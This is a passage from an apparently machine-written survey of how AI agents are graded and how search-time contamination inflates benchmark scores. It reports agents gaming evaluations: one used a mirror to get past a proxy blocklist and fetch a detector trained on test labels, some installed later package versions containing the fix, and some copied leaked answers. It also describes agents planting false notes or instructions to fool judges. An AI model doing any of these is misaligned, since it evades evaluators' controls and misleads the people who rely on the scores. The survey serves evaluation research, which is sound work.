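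### What other graders can see

Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with three existing graders that have access to less of the environment. One of them, Agent-as-a-Judge, is an early system whose name many researchers now use for agentic judges in general.

| Grader | What it reads | How it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The transcript, with all tool calls and their results | One model call per criterion | How the finished files look and calculate |
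| Archipelago | The files that changed during the run, as extracted text | One model call per criterion | Structure lost in extraction, and changes outside the files |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files that it finds and opens with its own tools | A planned sequence of steps | Formula links and layout, which a general file reader extracts poorly |
| Gandalf | The original files, the environment's tools and, if supplied, the transcript | An agent that chooses its own checks | Anything it decides not to check |

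The errors roughly fit these gaps. On the banking tasks, AutoRubric did best on literal values, which a tool call often records, and worst on visual presentation and accounting logic. Archipelago came close to Gandalf on these tasks, so the extracted text must have preserved most of the information needed to apply the bankers' criteria. But it fell far behind on OpenClaw, where success depends on whether the agent really sent a message or made a booking.

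AutoRubric came second on OpenClaw without inspecting the final state. A complete transcript can apparently replace direct inspection when the tools log the agent's actions and return accurate results. The four graders also differ in their prompts and procedures, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of Gandalf's lead comes from working in the environment.

### Checking an answer against its cited pages

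For web research, the relevant environment includes the pages that the system read. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark of 130 long search tasks, such as furnishing a room within a budget from a shop's current catalogue. Many of the answers change over time, so a stored reference answer would soon be wrong. Instead, each task has its own judge agent, a script that uses a language model as an extractor and a verifier. The extractor pulls claims and web addresses out of the answer. The verifier checks one claim at a time against the text and a screenshot of the page cited for it. If the page is irrelevant or won't load, the verifier must mark the claim as unsupported.

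The judge arranges these checks in a tree. Each check at the bottom scores 0 or 1, and the score of any higher point $v$ depends on its children, some of which count as critical:

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \text{average of the non-critical children} & \text{if every critical child scores 1 and } v \text{ has non-critical children} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

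The citation check is critical wherever a reader could reasonably expect a source. If the tram question were in the benchmark, a report that correctly gave the cost as 412 million euros but cited an unrelated page would score 0 for the cost.

To test the judges, a person repeated 720 of these checks and disagreed with the judge on 35. An experienced developer of the judge scripts reviewed those 35 and found that 27 were the person's mistakes and only 7 were the judge's, which gives an accuracy of about 99%. The true figure may be a little lower, because the developer reviewed only the disagreements and would have missed any errors that the person and the judge shared.

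These checks share the limit of Anthropic's groundedness check. *Mind2Web 2* assumes that cited sources are truthful, and one supporting source is enough.

### Whether the judge should read the system's copy of a page

Web pages change, so a judge who loads a page later than the agent did may mark a correct answer wrong. An agent might correctly report a hotel price of 180 euros in the morning, and the judge might find 210 euros that evening. The agent's own copy of the page would show what it said when the agent read it, which would help evaluators tell whether the agent misread the page or the page changed afterward. This seems to me the best argument for sharing a page, and it would apply even if nobody cheats.

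The argument against it is that agents usually keep text that a program extracted from the page, rather than the page itself, and extraction can go wrong. Suppose the tram audit has a table with separate columns for the approved budget and the final cost, and the extraction runs them together. The agent then reports the approved budget as the final cost. A judge that reads the same extracted text will probably agree, but a judge with its own screenshot could see the two columns.

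*Mind2Web 2* grades answers against a separate copy of the web pages they cite. Before grading, its software saves each cited page so that every check uses the same version. People step in when a site blocks automated visits. The benchmark also leaves out questions whose answers change very quickly, such as those about exchange rates. However, four of the judge's seven errors occurred because the software had not opened a collapsed section of the page that contained the decisive information. Such extraction errors tend to penalise systems that read the page properly.

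An evaluator could avoid some of both problems by having the harness save the original page and a screenshot when the agent opens it. The judge would then see the page as it was at that time but extract the text independently. This isn't always possible. *Mind2Web 2* ran most of the commercial systems through their public websites and collected the answers by hand, so it had no harness that could record each page. Saved pages also don't include sources that the agent missed.

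### How far Gandalf's safeguards go

The main objection to grading in the agent's environment is that the judge reads material the agent wrote. The agent can add a false note to a workbook saying that an auditor approved the figures, or write instructions to the judge in a document. Gandalf also places the agent's final message in the judge's prompt.

Starting the judge after the run helps because the agent can't watch it or adapt to it. The separate account can stop code the agent left behind from reaching the judge's files, but this protection depends on permissions within a shared environment, much like the METR arrangement that Houlamy and colleagues criticise. The protection is also weaker if the agent was able to alter the installed libraries, because the judge may use them to open the workbook.

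The temporary copy and the read-only tools mostly keep the judge from altering the agent's work. They also preserve anything false the agent left there, so none of the safeguards deals directly with a misleading file or a persuasive message. Gandalf relies on the judge to check claims against better evidence, such as the mail service's own record of sent messages. The banking tests don't measure how well this works against deception, because they used ordinary attempts by two agents that weren't told to fool the judge.

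Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested something closer to this. They turned recorded runs of a personal assistant into 637 pairs, each with one clean version and one containing a deliberate fault. Some faults were invented claims of success, and others were changes the agent attempted that never took effect. Without the transcript, which it had in the banking tests, Gandalf flagged 52% of the faulty versions and 43% of the clean ones, not much better than guessing. With the transcript, it flagged 74% of the faulty versions and 7% of the clean ones.

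Even then it did badly when the agent's claims contradicted the final state, flagging clean versions more often than faulty ones. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence isn't enough unless the judge compares the agent's account with the state. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain the result, because a judge that ignored the state should flag both versions about equally often. AutoRubric, which can't see the state, had the same problem much more severely, so something in the transcripts of the clean versions may have misled both graders.

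Archipelago caught all the silent failures and raised no false alarms on their clean versions, but it did poorly on most other faults. It compares snapshots from before and after the run, so it can detect that nothing changed even when an agent claims to have saved something.

### Checking each claim against its source

Sauron, the grader that Sanayei and colleagues built at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, separates the search for evidence from the decision to trust it. It can consult both the final state and the transcript, but it retrieves only small parts of them at a time. An investigator, which is a language model, looks for evidence and submits each finding as

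$$a = (x, t, \ell)$$

where $x$ is a claim, $t$ the type of evidence and $\ell$ the exact place where the evidence should be. A separate component goes to $\ell$ and checks. It compares exact values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, it asks a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence the answer. If the claim fails, Sauron returns it to the investigator with a reason.

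In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. One criterion is whether the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data. Another is whether the agent consulted the user's Chase bank account before reporting the total. Sauron groups these criteria because they probably need the same evidence, and a single account lookup in the transcript provides it for both. The report fails the first criterion because it gives \$1,147, while the account data gives \$1,832.48. The agent meets the second because it looked up the account before reporting the total.

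Each criterion gets its own verdict, with a receipt that lists the checked claims behind it. A final component accepts the verdict only if those claims support it. A criterion still open when the budget runs out counts as unmet. When Sanayei and colleagues gave every criterion its own session instead, the cost rose by 63% and accuracy didn't improve. Sharing evidence carries a risk, since a mistaken claim that passes the check could affect several verdicts, though the receipts at least let a reviewer find all the affected verdicts.

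On the fault test, Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. Its own makers designed the test, and all the runs came from one agent doing one kind of work, so the margin over Gandalf may be smaller elsewhere. When they removed Sauron's access to the transcript, its F1 score fell by 0.15, compared with 0.03 when they removed the claim checks, which suggests that access mattered more than claim checking.

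Sauron's checks confirm that a source contains what the investigator claims, but not that the source is true, so an accurate quotation of a false entry would pass. The method is therefore strongest with records the agent can't easily rewrite, like those Claw-Eval keeps outside the container. A cited passage might also contain instructions that sway the model checking it. You et al. recommend limiting what a judge's tools can do, setting explicit rules for when it should stop, and providing a way to pass unsafe cases to other reviewers. These measures reduce the damage a manipulated judge can do but don't prevent the manipulation.

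### How much of the environment a judge needs

The case for giving graders the original files is stronger than the case for sharing a live environment. In the banking tests, Gandalf graded saved workspaces, and its data tools drew on a snapshot. Dücker and colleagues switched those tools off and found no measurable change in accuracy. They think this is because the agent had already saved the data it retrieved, and because many criteria state the expected value. Gandalf kept its terminal and the files throughout, so the result isn't evidence against letting a grader open the original workbook.

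An evaluator could probably provide most of this in a fresh copy of the environment, as SplitBench does for code. That would remove the risk of altered software, but not of misleading files. Mailboxes, calendars and booking systems are harder to copy because the evidence is in the state of a service. The judge then needs permission to read the service's records, but an evaluator can grant that without running the judge in the agent's sandbox.

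## The case for a shared search path that is restricted, frozen or reviewed

A system and its judge can also share search from separate environments. An evaluator can't copy the whole web into a fresh container, and an agent researching the tram line still needs to search, so CAISI and the makers of several search benchmarks allow searching but try to control what the system can find. The argument for this is that a system doesn't control a search engine the way it controls its sandbox, so the main danger is that the search results contain the answers.

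| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Offline run | The whole web | Answers in the sandbox or the model's memory |
| Allowlist | Every site the evaluator didn't choose | Answers on permitted sites |
| Blocklist | Known sites that hold answers | Mirrors, copies and sites nobody listed |
| Transcript review | Scores from lookups that the reviewer catches | Lookups that the reviewer misses |
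| Frozen collection | Changes in the web, and any answer pages the evaluator keeps out | Gaps in the collection, and memory |
| Newly written questions | Memorised answers and old answer files | Answer files that appear later |
| Sequestered test data | Public copies of the test | Whatever the system's own queries give away |

These controls mostly deal with leaks, and the bias towards the bankruptcy story can survive them.

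### Restricting access

Leaving the internet on can make a test more realistic, because people who use agents usually leave it on, but it can also make a test less realistic. CAISI accepts that for some tasks full access is necessary, or is the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, treats information as contamination if it goes beyond what the agent would have in the setting that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can read documentation online but can't read the fix, because nobody has written it. In a test built from old bugs, the fix is online too, so an open connection makes the test less realistic in the respect that matters most.

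CAISI decided between these considerations by looking at what its agents had used the internet for. They mostly installed software packages. In security tasks they also consulted documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages, and in cryptography puzzles they used FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers. A human expert would do the same, so CAISI's security evaluations, unlike its offline coding evaluations, allow package installation and some chosen domains. CAISI plans to keep monitoring which sites agents try to reach, in case the policy proves too strict or too loose.

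Allowing agents to install packages also carries some risk. CAISI found that some agents on SWE-bench Verified had used a package manager to install a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. This is a good reason to treat coding tests differently from security tests, where a newer package is less likely to contain the answer.

A technical restriction also needs a matching rule in the prompt. CAISI found that its old prompts were too loose in some places and too strict in others. The Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up walkthroughs. The CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to the information, files and machines they had been given, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target software's source code, as human researchers often do. The new rule allows agents to download the source code but forbids them to look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that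 exploits it. Another new rule requires agents to use the described vulnerability, and an attempt that gets the same effect in another way counts as a failure.

Rules like these only help if someone enforces them. If one model obeys a ban on searching and another ignores it, the difference between their scores partly reflects which model followed the rule.

Blocklists suit tasks where nobody could list in advance every site an agent might need. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million unlabelled items, such as documents to be sorted into human-written and machine-written, and a budget far too small to run a large language model on each one. An agent might train a small model to do the sorting instead, and would probably want to download models and software for that. But the datasets and their correct labels are public, so the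 researchers sent all web traffic through a proxy that blocked pages hosting the datasets or models trained on their labels. When the proxy blocked a page, it told the agent that the resource was prohibited.

One agent got around this. It wrote in its closing notes that, because the main site was blocked, it had used a mirror to download a detector partly trained on the test dataset. Its run scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that a different model reached 0.925 without cheating. A closer comparison is with the cheating agent's own model, which averaged 0.742 over two clean runs. The detector probably helped, but two runs are too few to say how much. The researchers added to the blocklist and repeated the run, but there may be other copies of the detector on sites the list doesn't cover.

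An allowlist would have blocked the mirror, unless the list included it. But in open-ended research, an evaluator who writes a short allowlist does part of the search for the agent, for example by listing the city's website and twenty others for the tram question. A list long enough to avoid this would be almost as hard to check for answers as the open web.

### Reviewing the run afterwards

Because restrictions don't prevent all cheating, evaluators also look for it in the record of each run. Reading a few transcripts isn't enough. CAISI found solutions obtained by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and at that rate a random sample of 100 logs would contain no cases about three times out of four.

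CAISI therefore built a review tool in which language models read every transcript and people check what the models flag. CAISI made the first versions over-sensitive on purpose, asking the models to flag, for example, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. This produced many false alarms, but people could dismiss those, whereas they would never have seen a type of cheating that no model flagged.

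People then read the flagged transcripts and used them to refine the rubric. The model reviewers listed the numbers of suspicious messages so that people could find them quickly, and CAISI stored each human decision to test later versions of the tool. It also had several models review each transcript independently. When they disagreed, the rule was often unclear, and CAISI rewrote it. The finished tool still combines several reviewers' scores because a single reviewer sometimes makes mistakes and the combined score provides a measure of confidence.

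The reviewers also needed context. They had trouble inferring from a transcript whether the agent had solved the task, so CAISI told them. In the security puzzles, where an agent has to find a string hidden by the organisers, they kept flagging legitimate solutions as shortcuts. They did much better once CAISI showed them the intended solution, taken from the benchmarks' patches, scripts and write-ups. Specific examples for each benchmark of what to flag and what to ignore also helped.

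CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a paper, written jointly with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators, that sets out similar steps for general use. The paper's case studies use Inspect Scout, an open-source review framework that the institute built with Meridian Labs.

Sonthalia and colleagues used a simpler review to look for gaps in their blocklist. An agentic judge examined all 60 runs (ten models, three tasks, two runs each). For each run, it had the agent's files, reasoning and tool calls, the proxy's log of web requests, and the true labels, which the agents never had. It could call a run clean or contaminated, or refer it to a person. It called 59 runs clean and the run with the mirrored detector contaminated.

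That result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge's instructions counted a run as clean if the agent had reached the labels but certainly hadn't used them, so some of the 59 agents with clean verdicts may have reached the labels. The judge ran on GLM 5.3 Flash, which was also one of the ten models under test. The one contaminated run it caught was by GLM 5.3 Flash, so it wasn't lenient towards its own model in that case. But the researchers don't report a second reviewer or a human check of the clean verdicts, both of which CAISI found useful.

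Giving a reviewer the solutions creates another copy of them. In this audit the judge worked after the runs had ended, so the agents it was judging couldn't get at its copy. Later runs are at risk if the reviewer's files, notes or search queries end up somewhere a future agent can read them. CAISI would like benchmark makers to publish solutions in a consistent format that reviewers can process, but it also suggests releasing them only on request, because agents and companies collecting training data could use the files just as easily.

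Published transcripts carry the same risk, because the transcript of a successful run normally contains the solution. But they can also help outsiders check results. The logs that SWE-bench hosts let outsiders work out how much a loophole in the repositories' version history had affected the leaderboard. CAISI's compromise is to publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and withhold the rest.

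Evaluators disagree about what should happen after a reviewer finds a violation. CAISI thinks people can find and discard the affected runs if violations are rare, and suggests adding a second judge that automatically marks rule-breaking attempts as failures if they are common. Houlamy and colleagues oppose automatic changes to the verdict because the agent writes much of its own transcript. Their objection seems strongest when the reviewer relies on the agent's description of what it did. A proxy's log is better evidence because the agent can't edit it, and a request to a forbidden site looks the same in the log however the agent explains it.

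### Replacing the web with a frozen collection

An evaluator can avoid the live web by giving every system the same stored documents. The best-known example is *BrowseComp-Plus*, which takes questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that have short answers but take long searches, and replaces the web with 100,195 fixed documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built it because agents were answering these questions through commercial search services whose contents change and whose workings outsiders can't see. If one agent beats another under those conditions, the difference may come from the agent, the search service or the date.

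BrowseComp comes with answers but not the pages that support them. Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3, which had web search, and asked it for pages supporting each clue. For 124 questions, o3 returned nothing usable. They dropped another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the cited pages. Student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking whether the remaining pages supported every clue, and searched for more evidence where the pages didn't. This left 830 questions, with about six evidence documents each.

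A collection containing only evidence would make the search trivial, so the researchers added plausible distractions. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and stored the results. FutureSearch's RetroSearch similarly replaces live search with stored web pages.

A fixed collection lets researchers change one part of a test and keep the rest the same. Chen and colleagues ran the same agents with two search tools: BM25, which matches keywords, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that matches by meaning. The table shows the share of questions that some of the agents answered correctly.

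| Agent's model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead of Claude Opus 4 with the first tool and well behind it with the second. A shared collection therefore makes systems comparable only when they use the same search tool, and an evaluator who reports a single ranking should name the tool used. Search quality has a large effect on scores. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions when it searched with BM25 and 93.5% when the researchers gave it the evidence.

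A frozen collection also helps a judge, because the agent and the judge open the same version of every page. The hotel price could not change by the evening. The evaluator can search the collection for answer files once, before any agent uses it. In the tram example, the evaluator could confirm that the collection contains the audit and then check whether the agent opened it. If the bankruptcy story still comes up first for both the agent and the judge, the evaluator can see that the better document was available.

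A frozen collection can be out of date and can support fewer questions. One of the collections in *CORE* (2026), a study of research agents, is a copy of English Wikipedia from November 2023. BrowseComp-Plus lost about a third of BrowseComp's questions, and the loss was not random, because it kept only questions for which o3 could find evidence. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, tried to recover the lost questions by using Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 to look for working pages. This improves coverage but makes the collection depend even more on what particular models can find. Stored pages are also a poor substitute for live ones when the task is to operate a website. *WebRetriever* (2026), a benchmark of web agents, argues that agents' exploration and their handling of changing pages are hard to capture in offline tests.

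A small collection built around the questions may also make the search too easy. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) moved questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other benchmarks onto ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA had assembled for training language models, without these questions in mind. Using a more realistic collection seems to rule out most of the questions. When the researchers required every factual clue in a question to have support in ClimbMix, only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions survived, more than half of them after changes to the wording, the clues or the answer.

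The agents that selected these questions used the same BM25 search service as the agents that later took the test. This keeps the available evidence fixed, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues say. But questions tended to drop out if BM25 couldn't find the evidence for a clue, so the remaining questions probably suit BM25.

### Documents that nobody judged

To measure how well a search tool works on a frozen collection, someone has to decide which documents are relevant to each question. Nobody can read 553 million documents for every question. Search researchers have handled this problem since the 1970s with pooling, in which several search systems each submit their top results and people judge only those documents. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, made pooling standard practice.

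For a question $q$, let $D_k(s,q)$ be the top $k$ documents from system $s$, and let $S$ be the set of contributing systems. The pool is

$$P_q = \bigcup_{s \in S} D_k(s,q)$$

The judges pick out the relevant documents $R_q$ from the pool. If a later system retrieves the set $D$, its recall, meaning the share of relevant documents it found, is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap R_q|}{|R_q|}, \qquad R_q \subseteq P_q$$

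Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant because nobody has judged them. Suppose two systems contribute to the pool for the tram question, and the judges mark the audit and two engineering reports as relevant. A new system then returns the audit and the minutes of a council meeting that explain the water pipes better than either report. Its recall is only 1/3, because the minutes aren't in the pool. Recall measured this way favors systems that search like the original contributors, even if other systems find better documents.

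Chen and colleagues ran into this when they tested whether their collection was too small. They added millions of educational web pages, which made it nearly a hundred times larger. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of evidence documents among the top 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. Some of the new pages may have been useful, but nobody had judged them, so they counted as irrelevant. Answer accuracy doesn't depend on those labels, and it also fell for an agent running on Qwen3-32B, from 10.4% to 7.1%, which suggests that the new pages mostly got in the way. With BM25, the same agent improved from 3.5% to 5.4%. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that the search tools stay in the same order, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7.

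In BrowseComp-Plus, the original pool is also the collection, so a page that o3, the annotators and the Google queries all failed to find is missing from the collection, not just unjudged. This affects citations more than final answers, which a judge compares with the reference answer. The benchmark's citation precision measure credits only labelled evidence, so an agent loses points for citing a sound but unlabelled page.

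Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues reduced the problem by adding documents that their three tested agents had found or opened. But these documents went to a judge only if their text matched phrases the researchers had written for the question, so a page that makes the same point in other words may stay unjudged. An agent tested later will also have contributed no documents. An evaluator could have someone judge each unlabelled page that a new system cites, but this takes work every time, and the evaluator would have to recalculate earlier scores.

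Low recall isn't always a bad sign, either. On the 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85% correctly while finding only 12% of the documents marked as relevant. Many of those documents repeat the same facts, and an agent needs to find each fact only once.

### Keeping the answers off the web

Freezing the documents does not stop a model from answering from memory. Without any tools, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of the same 80 questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) showed how much agents rely on memory by deleting all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus and leaving the distracting ones, which is possible only with a fixed collection. Without search, six models had answered 26.1% of the questions on average, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. With search over the remaining documents, they scored 6.2%. The agents seem to have used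 search largely to confirm guesses, and to have abandoned correct guesses when they found no confirmation.

The same team then wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The team kept only events whose details wouldn't change, and only obscure ones, because a model may absorb big news within days. Three people tried each question using web search, and the team threw it out if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Checkers also looked for older pages that would give the same answer, and rejected the question if those pages could replace all the recent ones.

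Without tools, all 11 models tested scored below 2% on the new questions. With live search they averaged between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to the models no longer being able to answer from memory. Harder questions seem unlikely to explain it, since people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. The ranking also changed, with GLM 5.1 going from nearly 17 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp to almost 4 points behind it on the new questions. This change is less certain because so few models were tested. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new test was 0.74, against 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

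The team has posted its dataset of new questions on a public site, where a later agent with live search could find it, so anyone who reuses the questions will also need a blocklist. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by having agents continuously write new questions and retire those whose facts have become too well known. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0% on these questions, which is low but higher than any model scored on the handwritten set. The question-writing agents also find their facts through web tools, so the benchmark may favour systems that search the way those agents do.

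Evaluators can instead keep the test data secret and run the models themselves. NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to do this. An organisation submits unpublished data and a task, a developer submits a model, and NIST runs the test in a sequestered environment and publishes the score. The developer never receives the data, so it can't train on them. AITE started with three tests and results for one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases.

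According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. It warns against expecting a good result on these few tasks to carry over to new ones. The plan suits tasks where the data contains everything the model needs. A research agent would have to send queries to an outside search service, and those queries would reveal parts of the secret questions.

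With this many options, two evaluators can easily run the same benchmark under different conditions. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify whether systems should have internet access. CAISI ran the benchmark with access, then learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run it without. CAISI now asks benchmark makers to state what access a system should have and which rules belong in the prompt.

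General guidance is still at an early stage. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft, NIST AI 800-2, to public comment from January to the end of March 2026. The voluntary draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI's announcement sets no specific policy on internet access or contamination. A final version doesn't seem to have appeared. In July, guidance on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, still linked to the initial draft.

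## How much answers found by search raise scores

Blocklists, frozen collections and secret test data all have drawbacks, so evaluators need to know how many points a system gains from answers it finds by search. They can't learn this just by counting leaks, because some leaks don't change the score. For example, an agent might copy "412 million" from the answer file when it would have found the city's audit ten minutes later anyway.

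Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the agent retrieved a leaked answer, $a_1$ its accuracy on those questions, and $a_0$ the accuracy it would have had on the same questions without the leak. The inflation of the score is

$$\Delta = p\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

If 3% of the questions leaked and the leak raised accuracy on them by 15 percentage points, the whole score rose by 0.45 points. Logs can supply $p$, the share of questions that leaked, and $a_1$, the agent's accuracy on them. They can't supply $a_0$, the accuracy the agent would have had on the same questions without the leak. Researchers can estimate $a_0$ from accuracy on questions that didn't leak, rerun the leaked questions with the source blocked, or assume the agent would have failed them all, which gives an upper limit on the increase. The choice of method can change the estimated increase severalfold.

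### Copies of test sets on Hugging Face

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity in May and June 2025. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The paper flagged an attempt if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. The flagged share was about 3.4% on HLE for all three agents, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA, so the paper's summary figure of about 3% fits HLE best.

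*Search-Time Data Contamination* reports two main figures for the effect on accuracy, from different comparisons. On HLE, the agent Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the others, which is the "up to 20%" in the NeurIPS abstract. Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. They don't state the unit, but it is probably percentage points, because the matching chart plots a difference in accuracy. A relative drop of 15% would be fewer than 15 points.

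The rerun gives the better estimate because it compares the same questions with and without the source. With a share of 3.4%, it puts the inflation of HLE scores at about 0.5 points, while the 20-point comparison puts it at about 0.7.

Comparing accuracy on different questions can mislead, as the GPQA results show. The agents were slightly less accurate on flagged questions, where they had found the test set, than on the rest. But when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the flagged questions. Those questions were probably harder, which hid the benefit of finding the test set. An agent may search longer when it doesn't already know the answer, which gives it more chances to find a copy of the test. The comparison can also overstate the benefit, because famous questions are copied more often and may be easier.

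The detector looked for "huggingface" and the benchmark's name in the web address, without checking whether the page held the answer. For HLE the name was "hle", so a Hugging Face page with "athletes" in its address would also have counted. The detector missed every copy on other sites. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that those agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

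To look for leaks elsewhere, the researchers changed what the Perplexity agents could search. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Limiting search to pages published before the benchmark's release removed more, especially for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, though the agents still did much better than without search.

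This last result suggests that pages published after the release help. Some of them may repeat test questions, but others may be ordinary new articles, and the date filter depends on information that some pages lack. So the difference in scores with search on and off is a poor measure of contamination. Turning search off removes leaks, but it also removes legitimate research, such as looking up a compound's boiling point as a chemist would.

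### Three levels of leakage in medical questions

A copy of the test set among the sources doesn't mean that the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore separate three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or an exam site.
- **Question-context leakage:** a page the agent opens contains the wording of the question, or its very specific context, but no answer.
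- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its correct answer.

Each level of leakage has its own detector. The one for metadata leakage looks for patterns in page addresses. For question-context leakage, a program finds the longest passage shared by the page and the question and divides its length by the question's. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks for explicit answers. It may report a leak only if the page repeats long stretches of the question word for word and pairs them with the correct answer, so a similar exam question about a patient of a different age doesn't count.

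People checked the explicit-answer detector on two benchmarks. On MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real. On part of Medbullets, all the leaks it reported were real, and it found 83% of the leaks that people found. The 83% is a rough figure because Medbullets has so few leaks.

The main experiment ran one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical or scientific questions. The agent's logs are fully visible. The table combines the two groups with explicit answers and compares them with all other questions. The inflation column is $p$ times the difference between the two accuracies, which assumes that leaked and other questions are equally hard.

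| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest | Estimated inflation (points) | Total gain from search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 94.9% | 84.7% | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.3% | 0.3 | 12.2 |
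| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 23.3% | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0.4 | 3.0 |

On MedXpertQA, search raised scores by 12 points, of which detected answer leaks account for about 0.3. Undetected leaks may explain some of the rest, but most of it probably comes from legitimate help.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4% on the HLE subset. Explicit answers can't account for all of that, because the agent found only three leaked answers among the 149 questions, which could have raised the score by at most 2.0 points. The 4% appears to be the gap between the full score (24.8%) and the score on questions where no benchmark address came up (20.8%). That calculation treats every benefit from a suspicious address as contamination. It is also very uncertain, since 4 points here is only six answers.

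MedMCQA has by far the most leaks, with 507 questions, and best shows how much the choice of $a_0$ matters.

| Questions used to guess accuracy without the leak | Their accuracy | Inflation of the MedMCQA score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No benchmark address came up | 90.2% | 1.1 |
| An address came up, but not the question or the answer | 84.4% | 2.5 |
| All questions, with search switched off | 72.5% | 5.4 |
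| The question's wording came up without the answer | 61.7% | 8.0 |

Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are about equally difficult. This is hard to believe, because three of the groups in the table come from the same run, contain no detected answer and still differ by almost 30 points. The 90.2% group probably includes many questions the agent answered quickly. The questions in the 61.7% group are more comparable to the leaked ones because they are also online word for word, but there are only 115 of them, and the agent may have reached those pages because it was struggling. The true effect seems most likely to be near the middle of the range. Blocking the leaking pages and rerunning the 507 questions would narrow that range.

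The turn-by-turn record gives more direct evidence that the agent uses what it finds. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's provisional answers at the step where it retrieved a leaked answer and one step later. The share that were correct rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA and from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA. Steps without a provisional answer counted as wrong, so part of the rise may come from the agent giving an answer where it previously had none. But this can't explain the whole rise, because the share fell after steps where only a benchmark address came up, from 48% to 31% on MedQA. Sometimes the website listed the answer options in a different order, and the agent picked the wrong letter before correcting itself.

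They also fitted a Cox model, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the event is a correct answer:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_1 x_1(t) + \beta_2 x_2(t) + \beta_3 x_3(t)\big)$$

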